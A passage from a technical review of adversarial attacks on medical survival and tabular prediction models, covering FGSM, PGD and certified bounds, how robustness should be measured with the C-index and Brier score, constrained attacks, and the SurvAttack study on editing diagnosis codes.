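Experiments on classification offer some support. In the Leiden bachelor thesis *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, Scholten (2026) attacked TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables that can classify the rows of a new table without further training. On artificial data, PGD needed smaller budgets to cause errors as the number of variables rose from 5 to 15 to 25, though Scholten used only two datasets for each number of variables. FGSM did not show the same trend, but it also missed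 many errors that PGD found.

The survival datasets in the table fit this pattern loosely. The two with the most columns, flchain and LeukSurv, have the steepest bounds, but TRACE has only 6 columns and a steeper bound than stagec, which has 18.

### Small and heavily censored samples

A useful model has to respond to its inputs. Potter and colleagues note that a model giving every patient the same hazard would be completely resilient, but it could not tell patients apart. If two patients differ by at most 2 standard deviations on every variable and the network gives them hazards that differ by a factor of 20, or 3 units of G, the gradient sum must be at least 3/2 = 1.5 somewhere on the straight line between them, which is modest. If the patients differ by at most 0.2 standard deviations, the same difference in hazard requires a gradient sum of at least 15. A network that fits chance differences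 between similar patients must therefore be steep.

Large shifts in the output are more likely when the training sample is small, and censoring reduces the effective sample size. In a linear Cox model with independent standardised variables, each coefficient has a standard error of roughly one over the square root of the number of deaths. Even if none of 30 variables has an effect, the absolute values of their fitted coefficients will add up to about 2.4 with 100 deaths and about 0.8 with 1,000. When 83% of patients are censored, as in DeepHit's cancer registry data, it takes nearly 600 patients to observe 100 deaths.

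A network has many more parameters to fit. On stagec, Potter and colleagues fitted about 3,500 parameters to roughly 88 patients. The DRAFT baseline had a C-index of 0.51 on unaltered test records, hardly better than chance, yet its bound rose by 8 per unit of ε. Much of this network's response to its inputs may therefore be noise, although a test set of about 29 patients is too small to be sure.

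Among the ten datasets, however, the smaller ones did not tend to have steeper bounds. The largest dataset has the steepest bound, and the second largest has the shallowest. The datasets differ in their variables and in how predictable the outcomes are, so this comparison can't settle whether sample size affects steepness. Potter and colleagues also stopped training early to prevent overfitting, which may have kept the networks trained on the small datasets flatter.

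A close fit to the training data does not always make a model fragile. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that score a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. One type, kernel ridge regression, fits its training data exactly or almost exactly, yet withstood attacks better than ordinary networks. For survival networks, a link between small samples and steepness is plausible, but firm numbers exist only for the linear case.

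### Standardised rare binary columns

Suppose 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis, which the data record as 0 or 1. The standard deviation of this column is about 0.1, so going from "no" to "yes" is a step of 10 standard deviations. A budget of ε = 0.1 then allows a change of one hundredth of a diagnosis. (No real record contains such a value.)

This gives a linear model some protection. If the diagnosis triples the hazard, it adds 1.1 to G over those 10 standard deviations, so its standardised coefficient is 0.11. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can add only 0.011 to G through this column.

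In a network, however, G could rise steeply right next to the value for "no" and level off later. Every patient in the training data is at one end of the gap or the other, so the data do not determine the shape of G in between. This is plausible, but the results on the ten datasets cannot confirm it, because the two datasets with the most binary columns, LeukSurv (24) and flchain (26), also have the most columns overall.

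A related problem, which can be proved, arises with categorical variables such as tumour stage. These often get one binary column per category, and exactly one column is 1 for each patient. Adding the same constant to all their coefficients shifts every real patient's score equally, and the intercept or the baseline hazard can absorb the shift. The training data therefore cannot determine this constant, but an attacker who raises all the columns at once can exploit it. With four equally common categories that have no effect on survival, a constant of 1 raises the gradient sum from 0 to 1.7. Leaving out one column per variable solves the problem. Potter and colleagues probably did this, since they list four binary columns for the four categorical variables in TRACE.

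### Is the Cox form to blame?

DeepHit makes a useful comparison because its softmax outputs cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. Differentiating its survival probability S at month t gives

∇S = S(1 − S) · (m_after − m_before)

where m_after is the average gradient of the raw outputs for the months after t, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and m_before is the same average for the months up to t. The factor S(1 − S) is at most 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the Cox form. But the difference in brackets has no upper limit, so DeepHit can be as steep as any Cox-type network.

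In a softmax model, an attack that lowers the log-odds of surviving by 1 reduces a survival probability of 0.80 to 0.60. In a Cox-type model, raising G by 1 reduces it to 0.55. The two scales are comparable because, for a patient at low risk, the log-odds of dying nearly equal the logarithm of the cumulative hazard. The softmax offers slightly more protection, but the steepness of the function the network has learned matters much more. This algebra doesn't show which of the two designs learns the steeper function from the same data.

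The likelihood losses differ far more. If an attack lowers the log-odds of survival by 10 for the censored patient with a predicted survival of 0.80, DeepHit's likelihood loss rises from 0.22 to 8.6. In the exponential model, raising G by 10 increased the same patient's loss to about 4,900. Comparing the two designs by their loss under attack would therefore make the exponential model look much worse, even if both predicted almost certain death.

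Results within the Cox family also suggest that the form of the hazard does not alone determine how far a small input change moves the network. Potter and colleagues tested DRAFT, their own SAWAR, and AAE-Cox, which all have hazards proportional to exp(G). AAE-Cox first passes the record through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. On unaltered Framingham records, all three had losses between 1,470 and 1,480. With certified bounds at ε = 1, the losses were 1,670 for SAWAR, 22 million for DRAFT and 1.4 × 10²⁶ for AAE-Cox.

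The comparison flatters SAWAR, whose training lowers a bound of this kind, and the bound may be looser for AAE-Cox because of its additional layers. But networks with the same output formula and almost the same ordinary accuracy still ended up with enormously different bounds. (*SurvAttack* tried four types of survival model, but without gradients.)

### Linear models against neural networks

A clear advantage of a linear Cox model is that its gradient sum is the same for every patient, and anyone can calculate it from the published coefficients. The sum may be smaller or larger than a network's, depending on the data and the training. The experiments described here that compare linear models with networks under gradient attacks involve classification, and they do not show that linear models are generally safer.

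Scholten compared logistic regression with TabPFN on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which contain 30 measurements for each of 569 tumours. At ε = 0.25, PGD changed the label of 39 of the 137 test records that logistic regression had classified correctly, and 12 of the 139 that TabPFN had. At ε = 0.5, it changed 94 and 24.

The network's apparent advantage disappeared when Scholten gave TabPFN the 39 records altered to mislead logistic regression. TabPFN got 37 of them wrong. Changes that misled TabPFN existed within the budget, but PGD had failed to find most of them using the network's own gradients. So a network can be easy to mislead even when its gradients at the original records don't help an attack find such changes.

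The thesis also tested a small conventional network, closer in design to DeepSurv, on artificial data. Scholten compared this network with TabPFN but not with logistic regression, so the results don't show whether it is more or less robust than logistic regression. Scholten does recount a similar comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits. The same FGSM attack produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple, linear classifier and 89.4% in a more complex network, but the network was more confident in its wrong answers (97.6% on average, against 79.3%). Part of the gap in error rates may come from FGSM itself, since its single step is less reliable on a network than on a linear classifier.

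The kernel classifiers that Yadav and colleagues tested are also nonlinear, but they kept more of their accuracy under attack than networks with standard training. The gap reached 40 percentage points in multiclass tasks and 70 in binary tasks, sometimes when accuracy on unaltered data was nearly equal. These results, mostly from tests on images, suggest that a model can be nonlinear without being as fragile as an ordinary network, perhaps because its loss changes more gradually around each input.

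The linear models did look safer on one of Scholten's datasets, Haberman's Survival. It contains three variables on patients who had surgery for breast cancer, and the label is whether they lived another five years. At ε = 1, FGSM changed 7 correct predictions by logistic regression and 36 by TabPFN, out of about 55 each. But logistic regression was right for only 71% of the unaltered records, which is no better than predicting survival for everyone. It may have been hard to attack because it made so little use of the patients' data.

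## How should robustness be measured?

A robustness result means little without the model's score on unaltered records, as the results on Haberman's Survival show. For survival models, the choice of score also matters, because an attack can badly distort the predicted probabilities without changing the ranking of patients by risk.

### Ranking, calibration and treatment

In the invented cohort with the constant baseline hazard of 0.02 per month, doctors might treat anyone whose predicted chance of surviving 12 months is below 50%. Based on the unaltered records, they would treat patients A and D.

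| Change in the log-risk scores | C-index | Brier score at 6 months | Effect on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.13 | none |
| Every score up by 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | B gains treatment |
| A down by 0.35, the others up by 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | A loses treatment |
| D down by 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.13 | D loses treatment |

Raising every patient's risk score equally leaves the C-index unchanged. The Brier score rises to 0.19 in both the second and third rows, although only one of the two attacks damages the ranking. As *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) notes, the Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, so it can't show by itself which has failed. Raising all the risk scores can even improve the Brier score if the model originally underestimated everyone's risk. In the last row, neither the C-index nor the Brier score changes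 at two decimal places, but D loses treatment.

*The C-index illusion* (2026), a paper on calibration in published survival models, uses a separate test called D-calibration. In a perfectly calibrated model, the predicted survival probabilities at patients' actual times of death are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 10% of them are below 0.1. An attack that raises every G by 1 increases that share to 43%, but one that raises every G by 0.1 increases it to only 12%, which a test on a few hundred patients could easily miss.

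Under attack, a model's C-index can barely change while its Brier score gets much worse. This difference is easy to overlook on unaltered data, where *Beyond Cox Models* (2025), a comparison of survival methods, found a correlation of 0.87 between a version of the C-index and the Brier score. When Potter and colleagues replaced every patient's hazard on the flchain dataset with its certified upper bound at ε = 0.2, the C-index of the DRAFT baseline fell only from 0.921 to 0.905, but its integrated Brier score (IBS) worsened from under 0.06 to 0.46. Many researchers would not have noticed, judging by the metrics reported in *Position* (2025), a paper against relying on the C-index. Of the 92 works on survival models it covers, only 26 used the censoring-corrected Brier score, and 9 used D-calibration.

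A robustness study should also report the share of patients whose predictions an attack moves across a treatment threshold, counting separately those who would gain treatment and those who would lose it. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for classifiers, the share of predictions that change. This measure requires no recorded outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the new prediction is better or worse than the old one.

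In a Cox-type network, a threshold on survival at a fixed time corresponds to a threshold on the score G. An attack that can change G by r can move any patient whose score is within r of the threshold to the other side. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and doctors treat the riskiest 10%, an attack with r = 0.1 can change the treatment of 3.5% of all patients. With r = 1, it could push 29% of all patients into treatment, almost three times the 10% normally selected.

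### When two patients swap places

Suppose patient i died before patient j, and the model correctly gives i the higher score. An attacker who can move each score by r lowers the first and raises the second, so the gap becomes

(G(xᵢ) − r) − (G(xⱼ) + r) = G(xᵢ) − G(xⱼ) − 2r

The attacker can reverse the order of a pair if the original gap between their scores was smaller than 2r. In a population whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, about 11% of pairs are that close when r = 0.1, and 84% are when r = 1.

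The C-index usually falls by less than these shares suggest, because an attacker can't always reverse neighbouring pairs at the same time. If three patients die in the order of their scores, 0.30, 0.15 and 0, then r = 0.1 is enough to reverse the first and second patients, or the second and third. Reversing both pairs would require raising and lowering the second patient's score at once.

In the invented cohort, A's score is 0.29 above D's, 0.69 above B's and 1.39 above C's. An attacker who lowers A's score and raises the others can reduce the C-index from 0.75 to 0.50 once r exceeds 0.14, to 0.25 once it exceeds 0.35, and to 0 once it exceeds 0.69. With r = 1, the earlier attacks on the partial likelihood and the ranking loss reduced the C-index only to 0.25 because they lowered C's score along with A's. An attack can therefore be effective against the loss it targets without finding the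 worst result for the metric that a study reports.

### What a budget of 0.1 means

*The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) reports that in METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the standard deviation of age is 11 years among censored patients and 13 years among those who died. A budget of ε = 0.1 therefore lets an attacker change a patient's age by a little over a year. For weight, Potter and colleagues give the example of a change from 70 to 72 kg, which could easily happen between two weighings.

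Results for the same ε on two datasets are also not directly comparable when ε is measured in standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation of creatinine, a blood value that rises when the kidneys fail, is 15 µmol/L in a group of mostly healthy people and 60 µmol/L in a group that includes some patients with kidney failure. An ε of 0.1 then allows a change of 1.5 µmol/L in the first group and 6 µmol/L in the second, although the laboratory's measurement error may be the same. Even within the second group, a change of 6 µmol/L is a tenth of a healthy patient's value of 60 but a hundredth of a very sick patient's value of 600.

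A single ε for all variables is convenient but arbitrary. In the earlier FGSM example with age, albumin and blood pressure, age contributed 0.05 of the 0.082 increase in loss. If age is exact, but albumin can be wrong by 0.1 standard deviations and blood pressure by 0.5, the loss rises by only 0.04.

For a stress test, it makes more sense to give each variable k its own limit, c · eₖ, where eₖ is the typical error in that variable and c is the same for all variables. At c = 1, each variable can change by up to its typical error. This requires an estimate of each error, for instance from repeated measurements of the same patients. For a study of tampering, the limits should depend on what a person could change without attracting attention.

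### Reading a robustness curve

A robustness curve plots a metric against ε, starting with the score on unaltered records. The part of the curve where ε is small usually matters most because realistic errors are small. Potter and colleagues note that all the methods they compared begin to fail when ε is very large. This is expected because at ε = 1 an attacker could change every METABRIC patient's recorded age by more than ten years.

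One useful reference line on the plot is the linear Cox model's score on unaltered records. A C-index plot should extend below 0.5, because an attacker who knows the outcomes can reverse a good ranking. On a Brier score plot, another useful line is 0.25, the score from predicting 50% for everyone.

Yadav and colleagues also search for the smallest ε that changes the prediction for each input. The same search would work for finding the smallest ε that moves a patient's prediction across a treatment threshold. A hospital could then see which patients' treatment would change if their inputs shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, which an average over the whole test set does not show.

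How a study summarises its curves can change the conclusion. A fall in the C-index from 0.90 to 0.85 and one from 0.60 to 0.55 are both absolute losses of 0.05. They are losses of 6% and 8% relative to the starting values, but 12.5% and 50% relative to the margin above chance (0.5). The last comparison is fairer because the second model had much less predictive information to lose.

Relative changes become unstable when the score in the denominator is close to zero. Potter and colleagues report that, under certified bounds at ε = 0.8, SAWAR's C-index was on average 93% higher than DRAFT's across ten datasets. On flchain, SAWAR scored 0.866 and DRAFT scored 0.115, a difference of 653%. This dataset contributes 65 of the 93 percentage points, and the average over the other nine is about 30%. At the more realistic ε = 0.1, the average over all ten is 2%.

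Average ranks avoid this problem because they weight every dataset equally, but they ignore the size of the differences between methods. On Aids2 at ε = 0.1, all six methods that Potter and colleagues compared had an IBS of 0.137 or 0.138, but the ranking still ordered them. A method's rank also depends on which other methods the researchers included. Plotting absolute scores for every dataset is safer, with ranks or a median as a summary.

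### Attacks and certified bounds

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage within a perturbation budget ε, and a certified bound gives an upper bound. If an attack raises a patient's predicted one-year risk of death from 20% to 30%, and the certified bound for the same ε is 55%, the worst case lies between 30% and 55%. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing with the settings used.

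FGSM attacks and certified tests can rank the same models very differently. In Potter and colleagues' experiments at ε = 0.5, the average IBS rank under FGSM was 2.5 for AAE-Cox and 5.3 for DRAFT, on a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). Under their certified test, it was 5.6 for AAE-Cox and 3.1 for DRAFT. The bound may be loose for AAE-Cox, or FGSM may be weak against it. The tests also apply different perturbations, since FGSM raises the loss and the certified test raises every patient's hazard.

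For the same reason, the certified test proves a bound on each hazard but not on the IBS or C-index. A higher predicted risk reduces the Brier score of a patient who has already died, so the worst IBS may require lowering some hazards. A proven lower limit on the C-index needs both upper and lower bounds on patients' risk scores. A comparable pair is safe if the lowest possible risk score of the patient who died first is above the highest possible risk score of the other. The share of safe pairs among all comparable pairs is a guaranteed minimum for the C-index.

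### Signs of a weak attack

Several checks can reveal that an attack is too weak. They come from work on image classifiers, above all by Anish Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein in 2020.

- Random noise: draw many random records within the budget and keep the worst. If G is a weighted sum of 30 equally important variables, the best of 1,000 draws moves it only about a third as far as the worst case. A gradient attack that does no better than this probably has a fault.
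- More steps: the damage should grow with the number of steps and then level off. If 40 steps do clearly more damage than 20, the result for 20 was too optimistic about the model.
- Restarts: if different starting points lead to very different losses, there are probably worse records still to find. For a Cox-type network, the runs should include one that raises G and one that lowers it.
- Loss curves: plot the attack loss at every step for individual patients. A loss that jumps up and down suggests steps that are too long, and one that is still climbing at the end suggests too few steps. Yadav and colleagues use AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size as it runs.
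- Attacks without gradients: these use only the model's outputs, so they should normally do less damage than PGD. If they do more, the gradients are misleading the attack, a problem known as gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues check for it with SPSA, which estimates slopes by comparing the model's outputs at slightly different inputs.
- Larger budgets: a larger budget includes every record that a smaller one allows, so the worst case can never improve as ε grows. If the measured damage shrinks, the attack has missed something.

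Rounding can mask gradients in survival models. Suppose an attacker tries to raise a patient's predicted chance of surviving 12 months, which is exp(−Λ). In 32-bit arithmetic, this rounds to zero once Λ exceeds about 104. The gradient is then also zero, and the attack leaves the record unchanged. Attacking G directly avoids the problem.

### A post-COVID study

*Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition* (Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues, 2026) predicted which of 1,006 adults treated for COVID-19 in a Moscow hospital network would have lasting symptoms six months later. This is classification, not survival analysis, but the study's main metric, the AUC, resembles the C-index. The AUC is the share of pairs of one patient with lasting symptoms and one without that the model ranks correctly.

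The researchers attacked a graph neural network, their best type of model, with FGSM at ε = 0.1 and with PGD at ε = 0.3. They trained it separately on men and women and tested each version on both sexes. The average AUC over the four combinations was 0.589 on unaltered records, 0.503 after FGSM and 0.536 after PGD. PGD did less damage than FGSM in all four combinations, although its perturbation budget was three times as large and the researchers describe it as the strong attack.

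PGD took 20 steps of 0.01, so from the unaltered record it could change each variable by at most 0.2, two-thirds of its budget. The description of the attack doesn't mention a random start. However, short steps can't be the whole explanation, because 0.2 is twice the FGSM budget. If the signs of the gradient had stayed the same, PGD would have reached the FGSM record after ten steps and gone further. The signs may have changed, or PGD may have raised the loss without much harming the ranking.

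The PGD result understates the possible damage. Every altered record that FGSM produces is also within PGD's budget, so the worst-case average AUC at ε = 0.3 is at most the 0.503 that FGSM reached. It could be lower, since AUC can fall to zero.

The budget is also hard to interpret. Krivonosov and colleagues say the changes imitate laboratory noise, but their predictors are age, smoking and existing diagnoses. Only age is continuous, and real records contain no fractions of a diagnosis. The results show that the network's small advantage over guessing is fragile, but they are little evidence of how well it would perform on data with realistic errors.

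### Small test sets and a choice of C-indices

With few patients, even a well-designed attack gives an imprecise result. If an attack moves 3 of the roughly 29 test patients in stagec across a treatment threshold, the share is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 26%. If it moves none, the true share could still be close to 10%.

Metrics are similarly uncertain. Sierra and colleagues reported a C-index of 0.640 for DeepSurv on METABRIC (1,937 patients in their version), with a 95% interval of 0.617 to 0.667. If an attack lowered the C-index by 0.02, the new score would still be within that interval, but the drop may be real because both scores come from the same patients. The right approach is to resample the patients many times, calculate the drop each time, and report an interval for the drop itself.

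How researchers split the data and train the network also adds uncertainty. Sierra and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed from one part of METABRIC to another. Potter and colleagues trained one network per method on each dataset, so their results don't show how much a second training run would have differed. Their significance tests also treat each combination of dataset, attack and perturbation budget (ε) as an independent comparison, giving up to 240 comparisons from 10 datasets, 2 attacks and 12 budgets. Neighbouring budgets on the same dataset give nearly the same answer, so the p-values are probably too small.

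Researchers can also choose among several versions of the C-index. On METABRIC, Sierra and colleagues reported a C-index of 0.591 for DeepHit with one version and 0.660 with another, which compares patients' predicted survival at the time of the earlier death. DeepHit ranked worst of five models with the first version and best with the second. For DeepSurv, the two versions differed by less than 0.01, as expected for a proportional hazards model. If a study used one version before an attack and the other after it, DeepHit's C-index could appear to fall by about 0.07 when the attack had no effect, or a real loss could go unnoticed.

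Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer (2022), in *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures*, use the term C-hacking for misleading uses of the concordance index, whether or not they are deliberate. One form is to calculate several versions of the index and report only the most favourable. Another is to compare scores from different versions as if they were the same. In their example, this makes one model seem to beat another by 0.897 to 0.852. They recommend choosing the measure in advance and reporting every result. Robustness studies should do the same for ε, the number of steps and the number of restarts, since a researcher defending a new model could otherwise choose the weakest attack.

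The C-index also depends on the software used to compute it. At large budgets, many predicted survival probabilities round to zero, which leaves patients tied. Some packages give a tie half a point, and others give it none. Ranking a Cox-type network's patients by G avoids most of these ties. Sierra and colleagues also found that the Python package pysurvival reports either the C-index or one minus the C-index, whichever is larger. If an attack reversed a model's ranking and lowered its C-index to 0.2, the package would report 0.8.

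## Do the attacks still work when the altered record must be plausible?

FGSM can change every column of a patient's record, whatever the column represents. For example, an invented male patient with stage II cancer and no diabetes is 1.70 m tall and weighs 70 kg, which gives a body-mass index (BMI) of 24.2. The table shows his record after one FGSM step at ε = 0.1 on a model that ignores height. In the invented patient population, half are women, 10% have diabetes and the four tumour stages are equally common. The standard deviation is 15 kg for weight and 5 for BMI.

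| Column | Original | After FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.03 |
| Stage II | 1 | 0.96 |
| Stage III | 0 | 0.04 |
| Weight | 70 kg | 68.5 kg |
| BMI | 24.2 | 24.7 |

No real patient can have 3% of a diabetes diagnosis or be partly in two tumour stages. The BMI is also wrong, because a man of this height who weighs 68.5 kg has a BMI of 23.7.

A stress test for ordinary errors can allow more kinds of changes than a study of tampering, because a clerk may enter the wrong sex, and a BMI can contradict height and weight if staff type in all three. But ordinary errors don't put fractional values in a yes-or-no diagnosis field.

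### What rounding leaves of an FGSM attack

The simplest way to repair an altered record is to round its values. The constrained attacks of Silva and colleagues round whole-number variables to whole numbers and, for each categorical variable, keep only the column with the highest value. Rounding every column separately could give a patient two stages at once. For example, FGSM at ε = 1.2 could lower stage II to 0.48 and raise stages III and IV to 0.52, which would both round to 1.

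When ε is below 1 standard deviation, rounding binary columns back to 0 or 1 cancels every change FGSM makes to them. These columns have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so FGSM moves each value less than halfway to the other. Only the changes to continuous variables remain. In flchain and LeukSurv, where most columns are binary, rounding would remove about four-fifths of the worst-case change in G if all columns affected G equally.

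*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in classifiers. The researchers ran FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.3 on five public datasets, and neither attack changed anyone's sex, race or marital status. They attributed this to the coding of categories as separate columns, not to any safeguard in the attacks. Nearly all the continuous variables did change. In a diabetes dataset with eight measurements per patient, FGSM altered an average of about 7.5.

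The strangest records came from two other attacks, DeepFool and LowProFool, which look for a small change that flips the predicted label but set no fixed limit on its size. They raised one patient's BMI from around 30 to 59.9 and 67.1. In a dataset on criminal reoffending, DeepFool changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left him in the age group "greater than 45".

### Building the rules into the attack

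*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four kinds of rule. Some variables can't be changed, and others must stay within a set range. Each variable must keep its type, such as continuous or categorical. Related variables must also be consistent with each other. For example, BMI must equal weight divided by height squared, and the day's lowest blood pressure can't be above the highest.

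Requiring related variables to stay consistent can remove most of an attack's effect. Suppose G rises by 0.3 for each standard deviation of BMI and falls by 0.3 for each standard deviation of weight. In the example above, FGSM raises G by 0.06 because it moves BMI up and weight down. If BMI must match height and weight, lowering weight also lowers BMI, and the two effects nearly cancel. If height has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the attacker's best option within the same budget is to make the patient 1 cm shorter and slightly heavier, which raises G by only 0.018.

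An earlier attack, Constrained Projected Gradient Descent (CPGD), adds up how far the record is from satisfying each of these rules and subtracts the total from the attack loss as a penalty. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy found that CPGD rarely succeeded and developed a stronger version, CAPGD. CAPGD starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising. It runs from both the original record and a random one, and after each step recalculates any variable that the others determine, such as BMI.

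The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA, a slower search without gradients, only on records where CAPGD fails. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that come closest to a wrong prediction with a small change and no broken rules.

Writing rules for what makes a record plausible takes medical knowledge. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts the rules from the data automatically, as combinations of values that almost never occur. It runs a version of PGD for tables and then adjusts the altered record to satisfy the rules. Of the 53 studies reviewed in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), 28 dealt with relations between variables, and only 13 covered relations, fixed variables and valid values together.

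### How much success the attacks lose

The best medical test of these attacks uses WiDS, a dataset of 91,713 intensive care patients with 186 variables and about 30 relations between them. The networks predict whether a patient will die, so this is classification, not survival analysis. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy attacked only the records of patients whose deaths the network had correctly predicted. The table gives the percentage of these deaths that each network still predicted after the attack.

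| Network | Unaltered | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

Attacks can still work when the altered record must follow the rules, but their success depends on the method. CAPGD lowered the networks' accuracy by between 12.5 and 69.5 percentage points, while CPGD, with the same rules and budget, lowered it by at most 3.7 points. The results also depend on the scoring. Simonetto and colleagues count an altered record that breaks a rule as a failed attack, so an ordinary attack can appear harmless even when its invalid record has misled the network.

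On WiDS, the gradient-based attack CAPGD beat MOEVA on all five models. On a dataset of computer network traffic, however, CAPGD had no effect on any model, while MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero.

The same researchers compared attacks with and without rules in *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). Among networks with ordinary training, they found no relationship between robustness to the two kinds of attack, and they concluded that ignoring the rules overestimates robustness. This can't be true of the worst case, because at equal budgets rules only take options away from the attacker. If a network looks safer without rules, the attack without rules was probably weaker, or many of its records were invalid and counted as failures. (*TabularBench* also gives 50.3% for STG under CAA, where the earlier paper has 63.8%. The other four results agree and 50.3% is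 VIME's score, so this is probably a copying error.)

Studies still disagree on how much the rules protect a network in practice. An earlier study concluded that automatically extracted rules make networks more robust, since its attacks succeeded at most 60.0% of the time. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached a success rate of 87.6% with rules of the same type.

### SurvAttack: editing medical codes

A budget in standard deviations makes little sense for diagnosis and drug codes, which are either present or absent, so an attacker has to add, remove or replace whole codes. *SurvAttack* describes three earlier attacks on models that use health records. In 2018, Mengying Sun and colleagues altered continuous measurements while keeping the number of changes small. LAVA (2019) used white-box access to choose which variable to change and at which visit. MedAttacker (2022) needed only the model's outputs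 and used reinforcement learning to choose a code and its substitute. *SurvAttack* presents itself as the first black-box attack on patient survival models.

Its data come from a university medical centre and cover 77,809 patients from 2009 to 2021. The event is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and 84% of the patients are censored. An average record has 66 codes. The attack on one patient works as follows:

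1. For each code, list its closest relatives in the official classifications of diseases and drugs. Keep only those that appear in more than 75% of records with the original code. This excludes replacing type 1 diabetes with type 2, for example, because the two almost never occur together.
2. Remove each code in turn, and separately add each related code, and see how much the predicted survival time changes.
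3. Score each edit by this change and by how similar the edited record remains to the original. A neural network turns both records into lists of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Make the edits in order of their scores and keep those that move the prediction the right way. Where the edit is a removal, try a replacement as well.
5. Stop when the prediction reaches its target or the similarity would fall below 0.90.

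To scramble the ranking of a whole group, *SurvAttack* first shortens the predicted survival of every censored patient. It then raises the predictions for patients who had the event above those of all the censored patients, and tries to reverse the order within the event group. The paper describes processing the event group from shortest true survival to longest, placing each patient above the last, but this would put them in the correct order, so the actual program presumably does the opposite. Each patient needs only one attack, which takes about 18 seconds, or nearly 18 hours for the 3,549 test patients.

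The similarity limit still allows large changes. In the paper's case study, the attack made 11 edits to a record with 44 codes and reduced the predicted survival time from 6.0 to 4.3, yet the similarity was 0.96. The most commonly added diagnosis was a heart attack, in 12.4% of attacks. A real heart attack also leaves blood tests, heart tracings and prescriptions in the record, so a doctor might well notice a code without them. The paper's plausibility checks use its own network and rules, and it doesn't describe doctors reviewing the altered records.

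### Results for four survival networks

The researchers attacked DeepSurv, neural MTLR, DeepHit and CoxCC, another Cox-type network. For neural MTLR and DeepHit, the paper's results table appears to have its columns in the wrong order. Three of the columns give the C-index for the same patients before any attack, so they should be identical, but they differ under the printed headings. Moving the all-observed result from first to last makes them match, and also brings neural MTLR's loss into line with the 56.47 points reported in the paper's text. The table below uses the corrected order.

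| Network | C-index, unaltered | Random edits | Only patients with the event attacked | All patients attacked | Share of C-index lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.089 | 0.057 | 92% |
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.149 | 0.084 | 88% |
| Neural MTLR | 0.624 | 0.561 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 90% |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.517 | 0.069 | 0.064 | 90% |

The attack lowers the C-index far below 0.5, the value for random guessing, so it almost completely reverses the rankings. It also raises the average error in predicted survival time by 64% for neural MTLR and by 90% to 123% for the other three models. Most of the effect on the C-index doesn't depend on the details of *SurvAttack*. Two methods adapted from attacks on text classifiers, TextBugger and PWWS, also reduce DeepSurv's C-index, to 0.086 and 0.074.

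Editing only the records of the 565 patients who had the event, out of 3,549, lowers the C-index nearly as much as editing every record. Making these patients look healthier can lead the model to rank them at lower risk than all the censored patients who outlasted them. Editing only the 2,984 censored patients' records lowers the C-index less, leaving values between 0.14 and 0.31.

Random edits raise the C-index of all four networks when they affect only censored patients (DeepSurv's rises from 0.693 to 0.781) and lower it when they affect only patients with the event. Both results would make sense if random edits tend to lengthen predicted survival, perhaps because many of them delete signs of disease.

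### Are Cox-type networks hit hardest?

In absolute terms, DeepSurv had the largest drop (0.64) and neural MTLR the smallest (0.56), as *SurvAttack* reports. But DeepSurv started higher and all four networks ended close to zero, so the losses are almost the same as a share of the starting value. CoxCC had the smallest relative loss, although it is a Cox-type network like DeepSurv.

The paper also tests a group in which every patient had the event.

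| Network | C-index, unaltered | After the attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv | 0.550 | 0.413 | 25% |
| Neural MTLR | 0.517 | 0.393 | 24% |
| CoxCC | 0.549 | 0.455 | 17% |
| DeepHit | 0.559 | 0.481 | 14% |

With the columns as printed, neural MTLR and DeepHit would each lose about 90% here, and the Cox-type networks would look far more robust. This difference disappears in the corrected order, where the two Cox-type networks rank first and third of the four.

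Even without an attack, the networks rank these patients barely better than chance. Their higher scores on the full group must come mostly from distinguishing patients who developed kidney injury from those who had not by the end of follow-up. The results come from one hospital's data and one test set, so they don't show that any of these designs is generally more robust than the others.

### What the attacker needs to know

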